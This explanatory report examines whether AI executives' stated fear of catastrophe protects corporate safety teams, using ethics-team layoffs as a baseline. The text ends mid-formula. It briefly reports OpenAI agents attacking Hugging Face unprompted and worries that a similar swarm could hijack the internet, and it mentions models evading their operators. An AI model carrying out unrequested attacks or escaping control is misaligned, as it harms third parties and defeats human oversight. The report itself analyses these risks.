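# How leaders' belief in catastrophic AI risk affects the standing of safety teams

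## Background: ethics teams, safety teams and what standing means

Companies that develop large AI models employ staff to reduce the harm those models do. An *ethics team* studies or reduces harms that AI products already cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, listed several when he testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. AP reported that they included racial and gender discrimination, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. A *safety team* works on *catastrophic risk*, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Its staff might test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether the model tries to evade the people running it.

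A company that closes its ethics team mostly risks its reputation. Biased products can do serious damage, but mostly to people outside the company, and the executive who makes the cut can expect bad press and perhaps a lawsuit. Safety teams seem better protected, because several of the leaders who employ them have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which would include the leaders themselves. A leader who believes that should have a reason to keep the team even after a bad quarter or a change in the news. The record so far is mixed on whether this belief has protected safety teams better than concern for reputation has protected ethics teams.

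Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, with Musk as the main funder, and Altman now runs it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta serve as comparisons. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, a laboratory that Google owns. Musk launched xAI in 2023 and has since merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds the Muse models under Mark Zuckerberg.

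### The four parts of standing

*Standing* is a team's position inside its company. It has four parts, and outsiders can sometimes find evidence of each.

1. The team's continued existence and its resources. The signs are headcount, budget and reporting line, meaning whom the head of the team answers to. Budget includes computing power, since a researcher without chips cannot run experiments on a large model.
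2. Its power to delay a model. The sign is a recorded delay: a release or a training run that moved because of something the safety staff found. A written rule that permits delay is weaker evidence, because the company may never invoke it.
3. Its support from the board. The sign is a board decision, such as a vote or a dismissal. Directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, and safety staff can't.
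4. Its members' security when they object. The sign is what happened next to a particular person who objected. Resignations are hard to read here, because people also leave jobs that were never in danger.

A team of two hundred people that has never changed a release date has plenty of resources but no demonstrated power over releases. A leader's belief in catastrophic risk might well secure a team's resources without affecting its power over releases.

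### Three kinds of belief

*Leadership belief* is the view of founders or chief executives that catastrophic risk is real. A leader may state this view, hold it whether or not they say so, or act on it by giving up money, time or market position. People who argue about whether AI executives "really believe it" often fail to distinguish between the three.

Only leaders' statements are directly visible, and leaders have reasons both to overstate the danger and to understate it. Overstating it makes the product sound powerful and attracts recruits who want to work on the problem, while customers, investors and lawyers give leaders reasons to understate it. Evidence of private belief has to come from emails, sworn testimony or colleagues. One such colleague is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. According to the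 Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill all humans by the end of the decade, and that this is not marketing. His account deserves some weight because he worked inside both companies, but he was describing colleagues in general, which doesn't establish what a chief executive believes.

Costly action is partly visible. Outsiders can see that a product came out late. They usually can't see why, or how much the company lost by it. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner worked through a related problem: how governments and companies can judge one another's intentions on AI. They recommended looking for *costly signals*, statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. They described four sorts:

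- tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment and would lose face by breaking it;
- sunk costs, where the price is part of the commitment from the start;
- installment costs, where the sender will pay later, for example through sustained verification;
- reducible costs, where the sender pays up front but may earn the money back.

The first sort shows why it is hard to separate beliefs that leaders only state from beliefs they back with a sacrifice. A vague warning doesn't constrain leaders, but a specific public promise does if someone can notice when they break it and penalize them.

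### What the leaders have said

The most convenient record of stated beliefs is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published for people to sign on 30 May 2023. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed. Much of that centre's subject matter falls under ethics, so ethics and safety teams can't be neatly separated by what their members fear.

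Musk did not sign at the time, and The Next Web (2023) called him a "notable absentee" given his long record of warnings. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are among the signatories. None of Meta's leaders signed, which the organisers emphasised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signing required very little, since the one-sentence statement commits signatories to nothing in particular. A signature is good evidence of what these people were willing to be on record as saying, but of little else.

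Before OpenAI existed, Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought such a machine was less likely to be malevolent than to pursue some unrelated goal, need resources that people were using, and wipe people out without caring, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also wrote that humanity might not be able to survive the development of such a machine. His later remarks vary in tone. Shin (2023) collected several for Fortune, including a half-joking line that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime, and a more sober one that the worst case was "lights out" for humanity. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI," in a speech excerpted in indy100's *Sam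 Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that he also warned against "doomerism" and promised a "middle path" in the same appearance.

The 2015 post is the most informative of these. Altman had no AI product to promote when he wrote it, so his belief is hard to dismiss as OpenAI marketing. The post does not show how much he would give up for that belief.

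When asked in September 2025 for his "p(doom)," slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He didn't define "badly," so the figure may cover outcomes short of extinction. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His second was that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time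 were too weak to learn much from.

The essay drew suspicion about Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, had two profitable quarters behind it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but argued that even a sincere chief executive is the wrong person to set the pace for an industry he leads. The same argument applies to safety teams, because a leader can believe in the danger and still be badly placed to restrain the company.

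The gap between statement and conduct is easiest to see with Musk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he admitted three months later that he had never expected anyone to heed it. He launched xAI the same year. He has put the chance of disaster as high as 20%, and Axios reported that in July 2025 he added that if AI did turn out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Testifying in 2026 in his suit against OpenAI, he spoke of "extreme concerns." AP reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked to the lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, that Musk was building his own AI company despite all his talk of danger. His testimony that he had wanted a counterweight to Google is an answer of sorts. It is a version of the *race argument*, the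 claim that a careful developer must stay at the front because a less careful one would otherwise lead.

These sources contain less about Hassabis and Legg. Both signed the extinction statement. Hassabis also said that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward," with details still to work out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Their laboratory belongs to Google, so the view of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also matters. He said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high," according to Axios.

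### Zuckerberg's position

Zuckerberg treats safety as a feature that customers want. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026, but Zuckerberg did not. He argued that each laboratory already has enough reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for damage their systems cause. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. (Alignment means making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match what people intend.) In an August essay, he had warned that any policy slowing American model releases, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. By October, Forlini (2026) was calling him an "AI accelerationist", someone who wants the technology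 to move faster, in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*.

Yet Zuckerberg said Meta had held back Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security," without asking competitors to do the same (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). By his account, this delay was longer than the one he thought so dangerous as policy, and he chose it for ordinary business reasons. A delay therefore does not by itself prove that a leader fears catastrophe. Zuckerberg's silence about extinction also does not prove that he privately dismisses the possibility.

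His argument is close to the one that was supposed to protect ethics teams, that bad behaviour drives users away and brings lawsuits. It works best for failures that users notice and that a company survives long enough to correct, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. A loss of human control might not be such a failure, in which case the motive to prevent it would have to come from a leader's own fear rather than from customer pressure.

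### How Anthropic began

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a dispute about how seriously its leaders took safety. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he later explained that the group had seen early on that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this, but the group also thought that such an important technology had to be built with great care, and "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously." El Observador reported that another founder, Benjamin Mann, said on a podcast that safety did not seem to be OpenAI's priority when the decisive moment came. Both men were speaking years afterwards as heads or founders of a competitor, and had an interest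 in telling the story this way. On their account, though, Altman's stated belief had not reassured the people working under him, even though he had been on record for years with one of the industry's starkest warnings.

The interviewer suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing." Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made. He said that for about four years it had funded a team to study the inner workings of models, although the work had no commercial value during that time. It had published a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. It had also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to set off a race.

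In CSET's terms, the research is a reducible cost, since Amodei thought commercial uses were emerging. The framework is a case of tying hands, so its strength as a signal depends on the penalty for breaking it. The delay is the strongest signal of the three because Anthropic might have had the ChatGPT moment for itself and cannot get that chance back, although the estimate of what it gave up is Amodei's own. He described the delay as a choice that "we" made, meaning the company and its founders, and did not mention a safety team that had objected and won. The delay is evidence that a leader's belief once led a company to give up a commercial opportunity, but it does not show that safety staff could have forced the same delay on a leader who wanted to ship.

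## Ethics teams and the limits of reputation as protection

In the late 2010s, large technology companies began hiring people to work on bias, privacy and transparency in their AI systems. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), trust in the industry was falling and Congress was summoning executives to testify, so companies published ethical principles and hired ethics specialists. Critics soon accused the companies of "ethics washing," meaning that they exaggerated their concern for fairness to look good. If the critics were right, an ethics team was safe only as long as it helped the company's image. The fate of these teams is the baseline for judging how safety teams have done.

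### Decoupling

The Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a less accusatory explanation for this sort of team in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many departments and policies because courts, professions and public opinion expect a proper organisation to have them, even when these barely affect the work. The usual view was that formal structures exist because they coordinate work efficiently. Safety departments were among their examples. Once a society cares about environmental safety, a large organisation needs a safety department to avoid looking negligent, and it needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them.

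A structure adopted to win outside approval can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner. The university gains prestige, and perhaps grants and better students, but gets less teaching for its money. In terms of efficiency, they wrote, such spending is "pure costs." An organisation that refused to spend the money, or admitted that the spending was for show, would lose the approval it wanted. Organisations therefore tend towards *decoupling*, keeping a formal structure to satisfy outsiders while making daily decisions without it. The structure's goals stay vague, managers collect little data on whether it works, and employees settle conflicts through personal relationships because the official rules don't.

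A chief executive can sincerely approve of an ethics team and still run a company in which the team affects nothing. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith, and that decoupling might even serve the organisation well in the long run.

If anything, Meyer and Rowan expected such structures to last, since organisations that conform to outside expectations win support and survive. Predicting cuts requires one more assumption, that those expectations can weaken. A decoupled team brings in approval and uses up money, and closing it doesn't disrupt product groups because they don't rely on it. Its survival then depends on whether the approval outweighs the burden of keeping it. The company can be expected to cut the team when outsiders stop paying attention or when that burden grows. A team that starts delaying products, or publishing awkward findings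 about them, becomes a greater burden even if its budget hasn't changed.

The stable organisations in Meyer and Rowan's paper are mostly schools and hospitals, where laws and licences sustain the expectations. No American law required a technology company to have an AI ethics team in 2020, so these teams had much weaker protection of the same kind.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led the Ethical AI team at Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI laboratory. Gebru was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. In 2020 she and several co-authors, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that now runs chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft with 128 references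 that covered four main risks. Training the models took a great deal of electricity and money. The training text was too vast to check for racist or sexist language. Research on the models drew effort away from systems that might achieve real understanding. The models' fluent output could fool people, for example with misinformation about an election. Google had a commercial stake in language models because one of them, BERT, already helped to run its search engine.

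In late November an executive named Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reconstructs what followed, largely from Gebru's recollection and notes. Gebru's manager was allowed to read her a document listing the paper's faults, but not to send it to her. One criticism was that the paper painted too bleak a picture of the technology. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately. Gebru announced on 2 December that Google had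 fired her, but Google maintains that she resigned.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. He added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. Gebru gave a different account in her own email, which appears in the same article. She said she had warned the public relations and policy staff before she wrote the paper, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, found Dean's reasoning odd. He wrote that reviewers had always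 checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Mitchell then ran a script over her work email to collect evidence of discrimination. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking out confidential documents and other employees' private data. When Google suspended her, the new Alphabet Workers Union said it was worried about retaliation, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. The day before the firing, AFP reported, Google had named Marian Croak to head a new centre for responsible AI. (Croak is the executive who signed the extinction statement two years later.)

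Google kept its ethics work, and arguably ranked it higher on the organisation chart, but lost both leaders of its most critical group. This damaged the standing of ethics staff by making people who object less secure in their jobs.

This is hard to explain if Google was only protecting its reputation. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. Many researchers who read the disputed paper found it unremarkable, as Simonite notes, so publishing it would probably have harmed the company less than suppressing it. The executives may have miscalculated. But the other half of the prediction, about cost, fits better. The team had published criticism for years, and the serious conflict came over a technology that Google was building into its main product.

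There is some evidence of motive beyond the timing. Mind Matters' *Another AI Ethics Head at Google Gets Fired Over Diversity Issues* (2021) quotes a Reuters report that Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review in 2020 to keep papers on subjects such as the oil industry and content recommendation from getting it into legal or regulatory trouble. By then, Google was screening research for business risk. Nobody has shown that this review led to the order to Gebru, and her dispute with management was also about how Google treated Black employees and women, which would have caused serious conflict whatever her paper was about.

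### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff on 4 November. The layoffs included the team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which Rumman Chowdhury led. Musk wrote that day that he had no choice about the layoffs because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. He gave no separate reason for laying off the ethics team.

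Chowdhury's team did substantive work at Twitter. In 2021 its researchers found that the company's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter largely abandoned the feature. Later that year they reported that the timeline algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they examined. Twitter published both results, perhaps to look honest or perhaps because its managers wanted to know the answers. The published work doesn't show which. Either way, the managers who had supported the team were gone under the new owner, Musk, who had different priorities. He had been warning about catastrophic AI for years, but he feared machines escaping human control, which gave him no particular reason to keep people who studied photo cropping.

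At Microsoft the evidence of motive is more direct. In March 2023 the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that the company had eliminated its Ethics and Society team in a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. Schiffer and Newton had a recording of the meeting at which an executive, John Montgomery, announced the reorganisation and told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it in product groups and in its Office of Responsible AI.

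Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and cut the Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply them to products. This could be decoupling, in which Microsoft kept the part that outsiders could see and cut the part that affected daily work. But if Microsoft did add staff in product groups, as it says, appearances were probably not its only concern, and large companies often merge overlapping teams. Montgomery's remarks explain why Microsoft was in a hurry better than why it cut this particular team.

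Meta took a milder step. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 18 November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said that it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the move would help the work keep up with new products. Moving specialists into product teams is usually called *integration*. It might give them more influence, because they hear about decisions earlier, but it also leaves them reporting to managers responsible for the launch date, with no head of their own to take disagreements to senior management. Meta's explanation is plausible, but an outsider would need to know what the moved staff did afterwards to judge it.

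These cases match the prediction only in part. Public attention to AI harms was rising fast in 2023 because ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and two of the four companies reorganised or closed their teams during that surge. But the teams had become harder to justify. Twitter was short of money, and Microsoft and Meta were racing to release generative AI, which made every specialist's time and every week of review more valuable. Reputation gave the teams the least protection when the companies had the most to gain from speed.

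Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since they are well known because the teams suffered. Ethics teams that kept their budgets through 2023 didn't make the news. The cases also offer little evidence of why each company created its team, as opposed to why it cut it. "Created largely for reputation" fits the climate in which all four teams developed, but it poorly describes the work Google's and Twitter's researchers did.

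### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Two interview studies cover the daily work more closely. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, a year before the dispute at Google. Chowdhury co-authored it before she joined Twitter. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers recruited through contacts and referrals, left out people whose jobs were purely research, and sorted what they heard into themes.

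Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on ethics as individuals, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released. Most interviewees described organisations that acted when the press or regulators forced them to, and several named reputational damage as their leaders' biggest incentive. Some had learned to use this, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. That tactic only works if outsiders could plausibly find out, so it is weakest for harms that are hard to see.

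In the second study, Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. They gave everyone a pseudonym. They used decoupling to interpret the results but rejected the simple charge of ethics washing, because some interventions succeeded. Success depended heavily on who happened to be involved.

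Both studies found staff relying on individual sponsors. In the first, several people said managers listened to their concerns because they were senior, and others relied on networks of colleagues who trusted them. In the second, a former engineer called Morgan said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if that meant "getting in the way of somebody's product launch." A doctoral student called Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, thought leaders supported the work up to a point, since otherwise her team would not have existed, but hadn't given the team the authority to require changes before a launch.

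Ethics staff in both samples had trouble with metrics. Companies promote people for numbers such as revenue, clicks and monthly users, and there is no number for a harm that didn't happen. James, a former intern at a company that made its money from engagement, described his job as proving that the company would lose more by not slowing its product down than by slowing it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Engineers who wanted to help would ask what fairness score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no good answer. Some people told Rakova and colleagues that misleading metrics were a bigger danger than missing ones.

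Only the later study found that reorganisations then wiped out whatever influence people had built up. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. If an ethics specialist gets things done by knowing the right product manager, a reorganisation can take away most of her influence without anyone deciding to weaken ethics. Microsoft's October 2022 reorganisation, by contrast, deliberately shrank its ethics team.

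As a result, individuals carried the risk. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left when he realised that he would have to be the whistleblower, with nothing to protect him, if a problem surfaced near a launch. Several interviewees brought up Gebru as a warning.

Both studies give evidence of how ethics work fails, but neither can show how often it does. Both relied on referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, while those in the worst positions may have been too frightened. Outside the interviews, the researchers asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and one had heard of such a team. The sample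 is tiny, but the result fits how decoupling would look to product managers.

A few interviewees, however, worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of product development and sent sensitive cases to a committee for review and approval. These interviewees mostly liked the process. Others contrasted their position with that of privacy and security staff, whose checks were a normal part of releasing a product. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held on their early results, several groups independently asked for the power to veto an AI system, without other considerations being able to override the veto.

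### What belief would have to change

A leader who keeps a team to satisfy outsiders can ignore its findings as long as the team exists, but one who fears catastrophe should want the findings even if no journalist would ever learn of them.

Even if a chief executive believes in catastrophic risk and wants a safety team's findings, that won't influence a product manager whose promotion depends on a launch unless it changes what the company rewards and who can stop a release. Dave had once heard that getting a chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main metrics would change everything, and the same goes for catastrophic risk. These changes would also have to survive a new leader or a change of mind, since a safety team that depends on one convinced chief executive is in much the same position as an ethics specialist with one friendly vice president.

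The harder problem is how much money a company gives up by listening to its safety team. Microsoft's executives were in the greatest hurry once the models had become valuable. With catastrophic risk, the capabilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers will pay for, so the safety team's objections would tend to cost the company most when they were most justified. A leader's belief would protect the team at that point only if the leader feared the model enough to give up more money as it improved.

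## Why a leader's belief might protect safety staff, and why it might not

Spelled out, the argument that a leader's fear of catastrophe protects the safety team is:

1. The leader believes that catastrophic risk is real.
2. So the leader wants to know what the safety team finds.
3. So the leader will give up money and time to act on it.
4. The leader has the power to make the company do this.
5. Therefore the team is secure.

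Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

### Do the leaders mean it?

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. A related suspicion is that such talk brings in regulation that suits the biggest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts saw Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 as part of a coordinated plot to bring in such regulation.

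Coxon denied that the fear was marketing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of his thread. His remark about executives bears more directly on what leaders believe than his claims about AI researchers in general, but he named no one, so readers can't check what he heard.

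His finances make him a fairly credible witness. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which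 AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

This is hard to read as advertising, since Hubinger was admitting that his employer doesn't know how to control what it may be about to build. He had also made a similar case to colleagues, in a document for Anthropic's staff that he adapted about a month later into the post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). In the post, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. A company that only wanted to impress customers would not need its staff to argue this among themselves.

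Anthropic's prospectus, published in late October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, is more ambiguous. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a careful lawyer might have included the warning whatever the founders thought. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down, mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Journalists, who were struck by how much the filing contained about danger, were probably comparing it with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. If he is right, Anthropic talked less about extinction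 when it had shares to sell, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

So the charge of insincerity looks weak against Anthropic's senior safety staff, and probably against its leaders too. The case of OpenAI is less clear. Coxon contrasted the two companies when explaining why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

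He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, so he knew Anthropic less well. He worked on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He was not on a safety team, and a former OpenAI colleague described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. He could report what the people around him believed, but he had no safety findings of his own for a leader to ignore. His resignation is not evidence that either company treated its safety staff badly.

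If he is right about OpenAI, a chief executive's belief may not reach the people who make most of the decisions. His description of Anthropic is a bigger problem for the argument that a leader's belief protects safety staff. He describes a company where the belief has spread and people give it as their reason for going fast, so making its leaders more sincere wouldn't help.

### Would a believer want the findings?

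A leader can be terrified of superintelligence without worrying about the model due out next month. Hubinger's view that present models carry little risk and future ones a great deal is coherent. But a safety team mostly tests existing models. If its staff object to a release, a leader who shares Hubinger's view may agree with everything they say about AI in general and still think they are wrong about this model. Every model is a present model when the company decides whether to release it, so the leader's fear might not affect any release decision until it was too late.

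One could reply that nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, and that work on today's models is the best available preparation for later ones. A leader who worries about the future therefore has a good reason to fund safety research now. I think this reply works for research budgets but is much weaker when safety staff object to a particular product.

A leader who has already decided that the company must go ahead might prefer not to ask safety staff about the risks. An alarming result wouldn't change the decision, but it would leave a record that a court or a journalist might later obtain, and Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. But even this leader needs to know which safeguards to build. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release,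 and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. People who make such calls and are afraid of getting them wrong should want good information, though they can want it as advice without wanting anyone else to have the final say.

### Would a believer pay?

Amodei can cite a fair amount of evidence that he would make sacrifices for safety. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of ways he thought Anthropic had failed to live up to its stated concerns. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, which thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was its filters against biological weapons, which are set to miss very few dangerous requests and so also block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise their own looser rules.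 Amodei, a biologist by training, called this "very painful." He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and its decision to keep its Mythos models from general release for months.

Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agreed that the company had given up a lot through these acts, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. A more basic limitation is that Amodei chose what went on the list, and he naturally chose sacrifices that the company made. Anyone judging the standing of Anthropic's safety staff would also want a list of what those staff asked for and didn't get.

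He also said that the wait over Mythos had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. Because Anthropic was ahead, it could lose some time without falling behind. Its decision to wait therefore doesn't show what a leader would do if their company had no lead.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) provide some broader evidence on whether committed leaders change what employees do. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, they interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people who work in product management, about half of them with the title of product manager. They found the survey respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

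Respondents reported which of eight responsible practices they had adopted, such as protecting private data, testing for bias or auditing an AI tool. They also described conditions at their workplace, including whether leaders were committed to responsible AI and whether there were written principles, policies or incentives. For each practice, Smith and colleagues ran a *logistic regression*, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome varies with other factors, and controlled for company size and industry. Respondents who reported leadership commitment were more likely to have adopted every practice, with estimates between 1.94 and 4.42.

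The paper describes these figures as the number of times more likely a practice becomes, but they are *odds ratios*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 25% of people follow a practice without committed leaders, the odds are one to three. The increases would still be large, since an odds ratio of 4.42 would raise the share to about 60%, making the practice 2.4 times as likely, and an odds ratio of 1.94 would raise it to about 39%.

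It is harder to say what caused them. Each respondent reported both their leaders' commitment and their own good practices, and nobody observed the respondents at work. People who like their employer may give flattering answers to both questions, and people whose company runs audits may infer from the audits that its leaders care. Google funded the research. Respondents worked in industries as varied as retail and manufacturing, and most had jobs far removed from building frontier models. The commitment they reported was to using AI responsibly, which a leader can have without ever thinking about extinction.

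The most serious gap for safety teams is that the eight practices did not include delaying a release. Smith and colleagues mention delay as an example of an expensive action that needs support from the organisation, but their regressions can't show whether committed leaders make it more common. The closest practice to a safety team's work was adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only 14.2% of respondents, about 43 people, had done any. It was most strongly associated with a written policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.44, well above any for leadership commitment. The exact ratio is unreliable because so few people had done this testing, but the association fits what several interviewees said. One of them, whom the paper calls Jack, wanted managers to tell employees both that management considered responsibility important and that "this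 is how you'll be measured."

### The race argument

The race argument gives leaders a reason other than greed not to act on a safety team's findings. The argument is that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a particular company does, and that whoever is in front has the most influence over how the technology turns out. If so, a delay can make the world more dangerous by letting a careless rival take the lead, even if it makes the company's own model safer.

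Amodei's version emphasizes influence more. He calls his strategy a "race to the top," in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He told Calvin that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. Anthropic had made the point more bluntly in a comment on Calvin's list: "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better.

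A simple formula shows how the race argument interacts with belief. It is an original illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real company's situation. A leader who weighs expected gains and losses will heed the safety team if

b × L × (r − s × d) > C

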